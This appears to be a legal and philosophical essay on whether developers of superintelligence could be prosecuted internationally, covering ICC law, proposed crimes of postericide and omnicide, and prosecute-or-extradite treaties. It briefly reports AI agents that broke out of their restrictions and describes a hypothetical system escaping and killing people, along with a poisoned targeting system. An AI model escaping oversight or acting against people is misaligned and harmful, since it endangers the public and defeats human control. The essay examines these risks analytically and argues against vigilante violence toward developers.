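In *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani*, Duff (2018) now accepts that an enemy of humanity need not be an outlaw. But he denies that humanity can put anyone on trial, because criminal law belongs to political communities and humanity is not one. He argues that the offender should answer first to the community in which he committed the crime. He sees the International Criminal Court, which acts for the community of nations, as a second-best substitute.

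In *On the Humanity of the Enemy of Humanity*, a reply to his critics, Luban (2018) warns that local opinion can be too forgiving. After Sierra Leone's civil war, trial judges gave militia leaders lighter sentences, partly because the leaders had defended the lawful government. The appeal judges rejected that reason, and Luban thinks they were right, because an act is a war crime whichever side commits it.

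The same worry is stronger for superintelligence. Duff's argument would give a developer's own country the first claim to try him, which makes sense when most victims are his fellow citizens. But citizens of a country with a leading AI company may expect to profit from its work, while the danger falls on everyone. Duff's community of nations would have a stronger claim to judge the developer, but only once nations had agreed on what to forbid.

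De Wilde objects that good intentions cannot keep the label "enemy of humanity" under control. The Jacobins began by trying the king and ended with a separate system of justice for anyone they accused of subversion. He adds that international tribunals convict people without using the label. Luban concedes that the phrase is toxic when politicians use it, that lawyers can do without it, and that nobody should use it in domestic politics. He wants to keep only the idea behind it, that some crimes are so terrible that they concern strangers on the other side of the world. De Wilde is therefore more convincing about the phrase itself, since Luban names nothing that a court would lose by dropping it.

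Luban also accepts Sicking's criticism that lawyers misread the history of piracy, but he does not think the error matters. Analogies "are made, not found", he writes, and one that rests on bad history can still gain authority if it is useful and widely accepted. An advocate could defend the comparison between developers and pirates in the same way. Governments would still have to accept the comparison, and Britain never got them to accept it for the slave trade.

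### Rhetoric about AI developers

AI developers do not seem to be commonly called "enemies of mankind", but some of the language about them is nearly as strong. The computer scientist Cal Newport discussed the warnings from Hubinger and Marks in a post called *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*. The title describes a warning as a threat. Somebody who warns of a danger he is helping to create may be reckless, but somebody who threatens to kill billions is an attacker, and most people believe it is right to stop an attacker by force.

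The old label would encourage that conclusion. Belli argued that because a pirate was an outlaw, private persons could kill him. Someone who believed that developers were about to destroy humanity, and that no court could stop them, might reason the same way. With eight billion lives at stake, they might think even a slim chance of preventing the disaster justified murder. But a company would replace a murdered engineer and carry on, and the crime would discredit everyone who wanted a lawful ban. It would also frighten employees out of speaking publicly about the risks, which is how outsiders learned of Hubinger's estimate.

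Milder language can also raise Schmitt's problem. *Sinja Graf, The Humanity of Universal Crime*, a review, describes Graf's argument that anyone who calls an act a crime also claims authority to enforce the law for a community. A campaigner who says that developers are committing a crime against humanity therefore claims to speak for billions of people, many of whom want the technology or have never thought about it. Legislators who pass a ban, or governments that ratify one, have a better claim to speak, at least for their own citizens.

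Luban observes that the word "enemy" comes from war and "crime" from law, and proposals to stop superintelligence draw on both. Floudas wants an international agency with a mandate from the UN Security Council to use military force against violators, and MIRI's draft treaty would also let its members use force. Under the American and British bills, developers would be defendants, and the prosecution would have to prove its case. If Luban's limits applied to a group developing superintelligence in secret, a government would have to give the group's members the chance to surrender and stand trial, and could bomb their data centre only if it had no way to arrest them.

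## Could the International Criminal Court try a developer under its present law?

A government that captured such a group would need a court to try its members. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for the gravest international crimes and has 125 member states (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). But under its present law, it could almost certainly not convict anyone just for building superintelligence. Its crimes generally require people to intend a terrible result or to know that it will happen. Most developers, even as their critics describe them, are only taking the risk that it will.

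Suppose the Court's prosecutor wants to charge the engineer from the earlier example. She is a national of state C who directed the training of a superintelligent system in state B for a company registered in state A. The system has not harmed anyone yet.

### The four crimes

Article 5 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the Court, limits the Court's jurisdiction to the four core international crimes (International Criminal Court, 2021).

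Genocide means killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part. The engineer has no such intent. Even a developer who wanted to kill everybody might not fit the definition, because he would not be targeting any group for its identity. War crimes require an armed conflict, and the engineer was working in peacetime. Aggression concerns one state's use of armed force against another, and only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can be guilty of it. A company's engineer would not qualify, though a president who used a superintelligent system to start a war might.

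That leaves crimes against humanity, which private individuals can commit, even in peacetime. Under Article 7, acts such as murder, extermination, torture and persecution are crimes against humanity when they form part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and the accused knows of the attack.

The attack need not be military, but it must consist of many instances of the listed acts, and a training run involves none. The case would be different if the system escaped and killed thousands of people, but the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody had directed an attack against civilians. An accident that killed the company's own staff along with everyone else would be hard to describe as such an attack.

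The attack must also follow from the policy of a state or an organisation. A large AI company might count as an organisation. In 2010, when the Court's judges authorised an investigation into the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, the majority held that a group need not resemble a state if it was capable of acts that infringe on basic human values. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented because he thought the group had to be something like a state. Even on the majority's view, the policy must be to commit the attack. The Elements of Crimes, a companion document judges use to interpret the offences, normally requires the organisation to actively promote or encourage the attack. A company whose policy is to build a profitable product, at some risk to everyone, is not actively promoting or encouraging an attack.

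The prosecutor's last resort would be the final item on the list, "other inhumane acts of a similar character". This clause covers only acts that intentionally cause great suffering or serious injury to body or health. Exposing eight billion people to a risk of extinction without asking them could well be called inhumane, but a risk is not yet an injury. Many people are frightened of AI, but the engineer did not set out to frighten them, and ordinary worry would hardly amount to great suffering. The act would also have to resemble murder or torture and still be part of an attack.

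### Knowledge and risk

Under article 30, unless the Statute provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who knows only that a disaster may occur, not that it will, is reckless at most, and recklessness is generally not enough.

The Court generally requires a high degree of certainty about the criminal outcome, according to Coco (2026) in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader convicted of using child soldiers, the appeal judges required the crime to be a virtually certain result of the plan he had made with others.

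Under the American bill, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone could help a prosecutor prove that a developer who agreed with it was reckless. At the International Criminal Court the same estimate would help the defence, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent does not know that it will happen. The court requires virtual certainty, so even a developer who thought disaster more likely than not would not meet the standard.

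The Court's standard depends on the developer's own belief, so other people's warnings would matter only as evidence of what she thought. A developer who fully agreed with MIRI's leaders and carried on anyway might meet that standard, but few people would work on a machine they were sure would kill them.

Article 28 sets a lower standard for people in charge of others. A civilian manager can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that they were committing them or about to, and then failed to do what she reasonably could to stop them. A military commander can be guilty even if he did not know of the crimes but should have. Ignoring alarming test results from an AI system would not by itself make a manager guilty under this article, because it requires subordinates who commit one of the Court's crimes. An AI system cannot commit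 one, since article 25 gives the Court jurisdiction only over human beings.

If a superintelligent system killed people of its own accord, there might be no guilty human. Legal scholars call a case a "hard AI crime" when nobody can trace the harm to a person's criminal act. Coco reports that some scholars would consider punishing the machine, but he agrees with the majority, who reject the idea. Criminal law presupposes a mind that can form intentions, and a machine would not experience punishment as a person does. He also describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers, managers and officials contribute to a large system that a prosecutor may struggle to identify one who is responsible for what it did.

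Dropping the requirement of a guilty mind would avoid this difficulty. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Christine Carpenter to impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or recklessness, for AI-enabled attacks that are "ultrahazardous". Carpenter would consider how great the risk was, whether reasonable care could remove it and how unusual the activity was. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, all three factors would strongly support classing its development as ultrahazardous. But her proposal would require a large change in the law, since the Court does not normally convict people even for negligence.

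### No crimes by analogy

Earlier courts compared Adolf Eichmann and a Paraguayan torturer with pirates, but the ICC's judges could not convict a developer by making a similar comparison. Article 22 requires them to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. They must read an ambiguous definition in favour of the accused.

The rule that ambiguity favours the accused matters most for the vaguer parts of article 7. A prosecutor could argue that "attack" includes any large undertaking that threatens civilians, or that "inhumane acts" includes endangering them. Both readings are strained, and even if the judges found the wording unclear, they would have to interpret it in the developer's favour.

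The Court also cannot punish people under rules made after they acted, as Israel did with Eichmann. If member states amended the Rome Statute to cover superintelligence, articles 22 and 24 would still protect the engineer from prosecution for a training run she had already finished. Article 22 allows that her conduct might be a crime under other rules of international law, but the Court could not try her for a crime that the Statute does not list.

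### Attempt and assistance

Since nobody has been hurt, the prosecutor might charge the engineer with an attempt, which doesn't require harm. Under article 25, a person attempts a crime by taking a substantial step that begins to carry it out, if the crime then fails to happen for reasons independent of her intentions. But the prosecutor would have to say which crime the engineer was attempting, and she was only trying to build a machine, so the charge would still lack the necessary intent.

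By contrast, if police stopped a developer just before he released a system meant to exterminate humanity, a charge of attempted murder or extermination would at least make sense. His lawyers would argue that training a system is only preparation, like buying poison, and that a private wish to kill is not the policy of any state or organisation. They might win on the second point unless he had colleagues who shared his plan. He would also escape punishment for the attempt if he had completely and voluntarily abandoned it before the police arrived.

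The people who paid for the engineer's chips, or rented her the data centre, are even further from liability. Article 25 covers anyone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. It also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, knowing what the group intends. In both cases somebody must commit or attempt one of the Court's crimes, so an investor in a project that is not a crime under the Statute would not be liable as an accomplice.

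### Building AI for an atrocity

The law is much clearer about developers who knowingly build AI for an atrocity. Coco imagines a software engineer at a state intelligence agency who writes a social media algorithm that promotes posts inciting violence against an ethnic minority. The engineer knows the algorithm will escalate the persecution. Riots and organised attacks follow.

This case has almost everything the superintelligence case lacked. There has been an attack on a civilian population, people have been hurt, the agency's involvement points to a state policy, and the engineer knew what would happen. If the officials behind the project shared a plan to persecute the minority, the prosecutor could charge the engineer with intentionally contributing to it, knowing what they intended. Aiding would be a little harder to prove, because it requires that the engineer acted for the purpose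 of facilitating the crime.

In another of Coco's cases, a military specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy unknowingly uses the corrupted system, which strikes civilians as the specialist intended. Some lawyers would say that he committed the crime "through another person", a form of guilt that the Statute recognises. Coco thinks it simpler to treat him as the direct perpetrator, because an AI system is an instrument and not a person. He adds that the choice between the two makes little practical difference.

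Developers can also share criminal responsibility with the people who use their systems. Coco imagines an analyst who hides a weapon's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. If all three followed a common plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime, and each made an essential contribution, they could all be guilty of committing it.

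Recklessness remains a problem even when civilians have died. In Coco's example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school, killing children. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, so the general might be guilty under its law. At the International Criminal Court, the prosecutor would have to satisfy article 30's requirement of intent and knowledge. If the Court might acquit the general, it would be very unlikely to convict an engineer whose recklessness has not yet hurt anyone.

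These rules could still apply to some developers of superintelligence. An engineer who supplied a government with an AI system, superintelligent or not, knowing that the government would use it to round up and kill its opponents, could be guilty in the same way as someone who supplied a list of their addresses with the same knowledge.

### Whose nationals, and on whose territory

Even if the prosecutor could find a crime to charge, the company in state A could not be a defendant, because the Court tries only individuals. An official position would not protect the director of a secret state laboratory, since under article 27 even a serving head of state has no immunity before the Court.

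The Court does not have universal jurisdiction. When a member state refers a case or the prosecutor opens one independently, article 12 requires that the conduct took place on the territory of a member state or that the accused is a national of one. A non-member can also accept the Court's jurisdiction over a particular crime. The table shows whether the engineer's case would meet the article 12 requirement if only one of the four states in the example were a member and none of the others had accepted jurisdiction.

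| Only member state | Its link to the case | Would the Court have jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Registration of the company | No |
| B | Site of the training run | Yes, through territory |
| C | Nationality of the engineer | Yes, through nationality |
| D | A stop at the airport | No |

State D could still matter if both it and either B or C were members of the Court. Members have to cooperate with the Court, so if the Court issued a warrant for the engineer, D would have to arrest her while she was changing planes there and send her to The Hague.

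Neither the United States nor China is a member of the Court, and most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. The Court could have jurisdiction over a British engineer working in California, because the United Kingdom is a member, but not over an American colleague there. If both did the same work in London, it could have jurisdiction over both.

A disaster might bring a developer in a non-member state within the Court's jurisdiction. In 2018 the Court's judges decided that it could have jurisdiction over the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member, and it was enough for part of the crime to take place on a member's territory. If a system trained in California killed people in member states, a prosecutor could argue that part of the crime had happened there, but could not make that argument before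 the system had hurt anyone. Even then, the judges might not extend the principle to every act with deadly effects abroad, because the Myanmar case concerned a crime that by definition involves moving people across a border.

The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the Court even if it has no link to any of the Court's member states. It did so for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, though neither Sudan nor Libya was a member. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a referral. Russia and China vetoed one about Syria in 2014, and the United States and China are very unlikely to allow a referral about their own AI companies. The Council can also halt an investigation for twelve months at a time, provided none of the five vetoes the request.

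### Deference to national courts

Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC is supposed to act only when national courts do not. Article 17 requires it to reject a case that a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. A sham trial to protect the accused does not prevent the ICC from taking the case, and neither does one that the state delays without good reason.

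If state B tried the engineer for the same conduct, the ICC could not take the case. State C has no ban and would presumably do nothing, but its inaction would not stop the Court, because article 17 protects states that act. The fact that her work was legal in C would not be a defence either. Complementarity would therefore be the prosecutor's smallest obstacle. It would keep the Court out of countries that enforced a ban and let it act where nobody else did, which is roughly what campaigners would want if the Statute contained a suitable crime.

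### The Court as a model

Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, accepts many of these limits but advocates using the Court as a model. His *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* considers how states could enforce a future treaty that capped the computing power used to develop AI. Proposals for such treaties usually borrow from arms control. Pearce objects that arms-control agencies deal mainly with governments, whereas private companies do most AI development. He therefore recommends studying the ICC, as the leading international body that enforces obligations on individuals.

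He is especially worried about what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". A company might break the rules in one country and then profit from the resulting system in another, and no single regulator could check everything the company did around the world. He suggests an international body could defer to national authorities that were doing their job, as the ICC does. It could also borrow the Rome Statute's detailed rules on cooperation, since the data centre, the engineers and the company may all be in different countries.

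Pearce concedes that the ICC tries only natural persons, while the main offenders under an AI treaty would probably be companies. He also accepts that people may reasonably see genocide as far more heinous than pushing the limits of permitted AI research, and that states are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over dangerous AI development.

Pearce's concession about companies weakens his argument most, because the loophole he describes concerns companies. A fine on their worldwide income seems a better remedy than a trial in The Hague. Pearce himself cites the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines of €35 million for prohibited systems. The ICC's cooperation rules also bind only its members, so a similar body would have little power over a country that stayed out to attract developers. His suggestion about deferring to national authorities is more useful. A treaty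 could adopt it without creating a court, for instance by letting an international inspectorate intervene only where a national regulator had failed.

### A court under sanctions

The Court is already under pressure from the United States and is poorly placed to make new enemies. In July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle it "brick by brick, if necessary", according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). Only the member states can dissolve the Court, but the United States can make it very hard to run. In August it imposed sanctions on the Court's president, the Japanese judge Tomoko Akane, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026).

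On 9 October the United States extended the sanctions to the whole Court. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that they cut the Court off from American banks, technology companies and the dollar, and give American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Eight governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, objected. Newsday reported that staff had feared such a step would leave the Court unable to pay them, support protected witnesses or even keep operating.

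A temporary licence for essential dealings with the Court expires on 7 April 2027. The State Department has presented the time until then as a chance for member states to address American concerns (Jimenez Martinez, *Regret Is Not a Defence*, 2026). The members had to move their annual meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because the United States had imposed sanctions on the Court's elected officials (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026).

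The Court has no police force and depends on states to arrest people. It issued a warrant for Russian president Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member state, hosted him the next year and did not arrest him. Its 2024 warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant were still outstanding in December 2025, according to ARY News' *Rubio says US sanctioning ICC judges for targeting Israel*. By the summer of 2026 the Court had not held a trial for many months, according to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*.

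Member states can also leave, as Burundi did in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. A withdrawal takes effect only after a year, and the Court can still pursue crimes from the period of membership. In March 2025 police in Manila arrested the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte on the Court's warrant, over killings that took place before his country left. By then his political rivals were in power. A government proud of its AI industry would be much less likely to hand over one of its engineers.

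The American sanctions are especially relevant to AI because the dispute is over whether the Court can try nationals of countries that never joined. The Court says it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever their citizenship, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). A prosecutor would need that rule to charge an American who trained a dangerous system in London. Rubio has said that President Trump "will never allow" the Court to prosecute Americans, although DW reports that the Court has no case pending against an American citizen.

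## Could endangering humanity become an international crime?

The International Criminal Court almost certainly could not convict the engineer, because its crimes require more than taking a risk. Its member states could change that by adding a crime to the Rome Statute. Scholars have suggested two that might apply to superintelligence: postericide (endangering humanity's survival) and omnicide (destroying humanity on purpose). Neither is an international crime today. The campaign against ecocide, the mass destruction of the environment, has got much further and shows what adding a crime involves.

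### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), McKinnon defines postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She was thinking mainly of climate change. In one of her examples, an oil company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then goes bankrupt and stops, and temperatures rise sharply. She lists AI among the technologies that could cause a catastrophe but does not argue that building it would be postericide.

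For McKinnon, humanity is near extinction when there is an "extinction mechanism", a process that will kill everyone if it continues. The number of people left is not the test, since a few thousand early humans lived in east Africa for millennia without being about to die out. A person commits postericide by doing the kind of thing that creates or worsens such a mechanism, even if nobody has died. McKinnon compares the crime to drunk driving, for which legislators set an alcohol limit using evidence about fatal crashes. A driver who exceeds the limit is guilty even if he gets home safely. But nobody has accident statistics for superintelligence, so legislators would have to set a limit using theory and tests on weaker systems.

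McKinnon assesses the level of risk with a test borrowed from the philosopher Henry Shue. Shue thinks people should stop arguing about exact probabilities when the possible losses are massive, the cost of preventing them is not excessive, and the danger is significant. A danger can count as significant without a numerical probability if people understand well how the disaster would happen and the conditions for it are building up.

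McKinnon also argues that postericide fits the purposes of existing international criminal law. The philosopher Larry May argued that an atrocity harms humanity itself only if the attackers choose their victims for their membership in a group, such as a religion. On that view, a threat to everyone would not count, because it singles nobody out. McKinnon rejects this condition and prefers the theory of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who would let international law intervene whenever a state commits or permits widespread violations of basic rights. She argues that people cannot rely on any of their rights without security, and that a danger of near extinction takes security away from everyone. This rights-based view is easier to defend than May's because it does not treat humanity as a single victim.

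Her other argument is weaker. She claims that human beings, including those not yet born, form a community whose members must answer to one another. But criminal courts normally act for a political community with its own laws and government, and humanity is not organised that way.

The Rome Statute contains a narrow precedent for a crime of endangerment, although McKinnon says that international law has none. Under the statute, subjecting prisoners to unjustified medical or scientific experiments that "seriously endanger" their health is a war crime. The provision applies only in armed conflict and to people in the enemy's power, but it shows that states have been willing to punish the creation of a danger.

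### Omnicide

Supporters of a crime of omnicide argue that it differs from genocide and crimes against humanity, neither of which is a good fit for a lone attacker who wants to kill everybody. They want a separate convention soon, because technologies with peaceful uses may also let small groups wipe out humanity.

A separate convention would have a practical advantage over an amendment to the Rome Statute, because countries could join it without joining the Court. The United States and China have both ratified the Genocide Convention of 1948, but neither belongs to the Court. Most governments could probably agree that exterminating humanity should be banned, although those with nuclear weapons would want to be sure that the ban did not cover their arsenals. Because a successful offender would leave nobody alive to hold a trial, the convention would have to punish attempts and preparations.

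### A developer who accepts a 10 per cent risk

Suppose a developer sincerely expects superintelligence to cure diseases and save many lives, but builds it despite thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. McKinnon mentions that the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. The developer is accepting roughly a century's worth of that risk in a single project.

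Someone who knowingly risks human extinction is not guilty of omnicide if he does not want anyone to die and thinks that they probably won't. An omnicide convention could include a lesser offence for such people, much as national law has manslaughter as well as murder, and that offence would be essentially the same as postericide.

Postericide might cover him, because recklessness is enough. His lawyers could argue that the 10 per cent figure is only a guess. McKinnon answers that people can know an act makes a disaster more likely without knowing by how much. But Shue's test requires them to understand how the disaster would happen, and McKinnon puts AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory than for climate change. A prosecutor could reply that the basic mechanism is simple: a system more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with their survival,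 and they cannot stop it. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their restrictions would help show that the conditions for this were developing. Still, experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is, so the test is harder to meet for AI than for climate change.

A developer's own estimate of the risk proves what he believed, but not that the danger was real. If courts relied on such estimates alone, they would punish an engineer who thought carefully about the risk and published a figure, but not a colleague who never considered it.

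He could also argue that the risk was justified. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if he believes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, he can calculate that it would make up for the risk in less than fifteen years. But he leaves out everyone who would have been born later. He also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, when he could wait for better safety methods. Shue's test depends on whether prevention would cause excessive losses, which in this case means the losses from waiting. McKinnon does not try to estimate those losses, and a court would struggle to do so.

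McKinnon defines reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. Read literally, this definition would acquit a developer who sincerely thinks the risk is worth taking. English courts avoid the problem by asking whether the defendant knew of the risk and then deciding for themselves whether it was reasonable to take it. Postericide would need a similar rule, because otherwise the developers most convinced that the risk was justified would be the hardest to convict.

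A developer who honestly believes his system is safe is in a different position, because he is not aware of any serious risk. The law could still punish him if he deliberately avoided learning about the danger. It could go further and punish carelessness, but a long prison sentence for an honest mistake about a new technology would be hard to defend.

Finally, hundreds of people may have worked on the system, using methods that others published and chips that others made. This is less of a problem for a crime of endangerment, because the prosecutor does not have to trace a death to anyone's decision, but she would still have to show that each defendant helped to create the danger. McKinnon is concerned with people and organisations that have far more influence than ordinary people, whom she does not blame for their small greenhouse gas emissions. By the same reasoning, the executive who approved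 a training run would be a natural defendant, but a junior programmer would not.

The executive might argue that a rival would have built the system anyway, but a drunk driver cannot defend himself by pointing out that other drunks were on the road. The executive would have a better argument than the driver if his company was more careful than its rivals and its success kept them from building something worse.

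### The ecocide campaign

The biologist Arthur Galston, horrified by the American use of Agent Orange to strip Vietnam's forests, coined the word "ecocide" in 1970, according to *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism* (Winter, 2023). The UN's International Law Commission discussed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s without agreeing on a definition. In 2021 a panel of experts working with the campaign group Stop Ecocide International published a definition short enough to insert into the Rome Statute.

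The panel defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows the acts are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. An act is wanton if the person shows "reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits. As with postericide, the crime is complete once the person has created the danger.

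According to the commentary on the proposal in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), the panel did not keep the Court's usual requirement of near certainty because people who severely damage the environment are rarely that certain of the result. Article 30 allows a crime to have its own mental standard, so the panel chose one close to recklessness. This standard also covers people too indifferent to consider the damage at all.

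Anyone drafting a crime of postericide could copy that standard, but its test of "clearly excessive" damage would be dangerous because the developer could use his calculation of lives saved as a defence. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, proposes exploring a less demanding test, such as whether the risk was unjustified. She also raises the possibility that no benefit could excuse some kinds of damage. The laws of war already include such a rule in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage whatever the military advantage. Human extinction seems an obvious case for a similar rule, but the law would have to ignore very small risks, or it might ban ordinary research on viruses.

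Winter criticises the word "unlawful" because it would usually refer to national law, so a government could protect polluters by keeping their work legal. A government could protect AI developers in the same way. In a country with no ban, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that the developer's work was wanton.

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed the panel's definition of ecocide to the Court's members in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported it, as Killean, Lentz and colleagues note in *Ecocide Question* (2026). The members' working group spent much of 2025 on the crime of aggression instead, according to Jojo Mehta, head of Stop Ecocide International, in The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*. As of 2026, ecocide is still only a proposal at the Court.

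The campaign has done better in national parliaments. Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026, and Mauritius adopted one in April with sentences of up to ten years, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Croatia's government sent a similar law to its parliament in September. Mehta also points to a vote at a world conservation congress in October 2025, where only a handful of the 46 voting states opposed recognising the crime. The opponents included Norway and Saudi Arabia, both large oil producers. Countries with large AI companies would have a similar reason to oppose a crime of reckless AI development.

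### Amending the Rome Statute

Any member state can propose an amendment under article 121. If the members cannot reach a consensus, two-thirds of them must vote for it, currently 84 of 125. But an amendment that adds a crime takes effect only for the members that ratify it, one year after each does so. Most other amendments bind every member once seven-eighths have ratified them.

If a member state does not ratify a new crime, the Court cannot try that crime "when committed by that State Party's nationals or on its territory". Suppose states B and C in the engineer's case both belong to the Court, but only B ratifies a new crime of reckless AI development. The Court could not try the engineer for her work in B, because she is a national of C.

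Oddly, the text gives this protection only to members, so the engineer would be easier to prosecute if C had never joined the Court than if C had joined and rejected the amendment. When members added some war crimes in 2010, they recorded their understanding that non-members would receive the same protection. If they did so again, the Court could not try an American for the new crime even if he had worked in a country that had ratified the amendment.

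Ratification is also slow. By November 2024, 46 states had ratified the 2010 amendments on aggression. Only 18 had ratified a 2019 amendment that made it a war crime to starve civilians in a civil war, though hardly any government would defend the practice. In July 2025 the ICC's Assembly of States Parties considered widening the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. Some members saw a gap in the law, while others thought the existing limits were a fair compromise. They postponed the question to a special session in 2029.

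American sanctions have made a new crime even less likely. In November 2026, Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* warned of growing signs that members were preparing to change the Statute to meet President Trump's demands. Van den Berg reported that on 7 December the members unanimously approved terms for diplomatic contacts with the United States. Governments that want the sanctions lifted are unlikely to propose a crime for which many of the obvious suspects would be American. McKinnon accepts that if postericide would make international criminal law more fragile, there may be good strategic reasons not to push for it.

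### An illustrative offence

The wording below illustrates how a crime of reckless superintelligence development might look. It is not an existing law or a proposal by any government or campaign.

> A person commits a crime if they direct, fund or control the development of an AI system beyond a limit set by treaty, the work creates a substantial danger of killing most of humanity, and they know of that danger or deliberately avoid learning of it. The crime is complete even if nobody is harmed. Expecting the benefits to outweigh the danger is not a defence.

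| Element | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Directing, funding or controlling the work | Covers executives, officials and investors but not junior staff. The Court could not try the company itself. |
| Going beyond a limit agreed by treaty | Tells developers in advance what is forbidden and stops one government from making the work lawful. No such limit exists yet. |
| A substantial danger of killing most of humanity | Keeps minor breaches out of the Court. Judges would look at the evidence available at the time as well as the defendant's own estimate. This would be the hardest element to prove. |
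| Knowing of the danger, or deliberately avoiding learning of it | Replaces the Court's usual requirement of near certainty. Mere carelessness would not be enough. |
| No need for actual harm | Allows a prosecution before a disaster, as with drunk driving. |
| No defence of expected benefits | Leaves it to the states that set the limit, and not to each developer, to decide which risks are worth taking. |

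The developer who accepted a 10 per cent risk would be guilty if he had exceeded the limit and the judges agreed that the danger was substantial. A colleague who honestly believed the system was safe would not be guilty of this crime, but a national court could still punish her for exceeding the limit.

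## Could a treaty oblige states to prosecute or extradite developers?

States could also agree by treaty, without amending the Rome Statute, to prosecute or extradite any superintelligence developer found on their territory. States have accepted this duty for half a century, mostly for hijackers, hostage-takers and torturers. They have been less willing to apply it to weapons developers, the closest precedent.

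### From arrest to trial

The model for such a treaty is the Hague hijacking convention of 1970. Hijackers tried to seize more than eighty aircraft in 1969, and some escaped trial by landing in a country that sympathised with them or had no law that covered the crime. Members of the convention must make hijacking an offence with severe penalties. The state where the aircraft is registered and the state where it lands with the hijacker aboard must both be able to try him. Any other member that later finds him on its territory must also be able to try him if it does not extradite him, because otherwise it could arrest him but have no offence to charge him with.

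The 1984 Convention against Torture uses the same method. Suppose a member state finds a foreign torturer on its territory. Article 5 has already required it to give its courts jurisdiction over such people if it does not extradite them. Article 6 requires it to detain him if the evidence justifies it, begin an inquiry immediately, and notify the states with closer links to the case, such as his own. Article 7 then requires it to extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors, who must treat it like any other serious crime. Article 8 makes extradition easier by adding torture to the offences covered by every existing extradition treaty between members.

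The duty is to submit the case for prosecution, but prosecutors may still drop it if the evidence is weak.

### Belgium v. Senegal

The leading judgment on this duty is the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012). It concerned Senegal's delay in trying Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad. Victims filed a complaint against him in Senegal in January 2000. Senegal's courts held that they had no jurisdiction because parliament had never passed the law that the Torture Convention required. Belgium asked for his extradition in 2005, but a Senegalese court held that he was immune as a former head of state. Senegal changed its law in 2007 but then said it could not afford the trial, and Belgium sued in 2009.

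The judges held by fourteen votes to two that Senegal had broken the convention. It should have begun an inquiry in 2000 at the latest and submitted the case to its prosecutors, whether or not anyone had asked for Habré's extradition. The convention obliges a state to prosecute, and extradition is an option that releases the state from that obligation. The court also rejected Senegal's excuses, including its lack of money and its own national law.

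In Belgium v. Senegal (2012), the International Court of Justice held that each party to the Convention against Torture owes its duty to prosecute or extradite suspects to all the other parties, so any of them can complain of a breach. Belgium could therefore sue Senegal over Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, without showing that he had harmed any Belgians. An AI treaty with the same rule would let a country with no AI industry sue another party that sheltered a developer.

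However, the judgment covered only the treaty, because the court held that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether customary law also obliged Senegal to prosecute crimes against humanity. Judge Ronny Abraham thought the court did have jurisdiction, but that no such customary duty existed for crimes committed abroad by and against foreigners. The treaty duty also applied only to torture committed after Senegal joined the convention in 1987.

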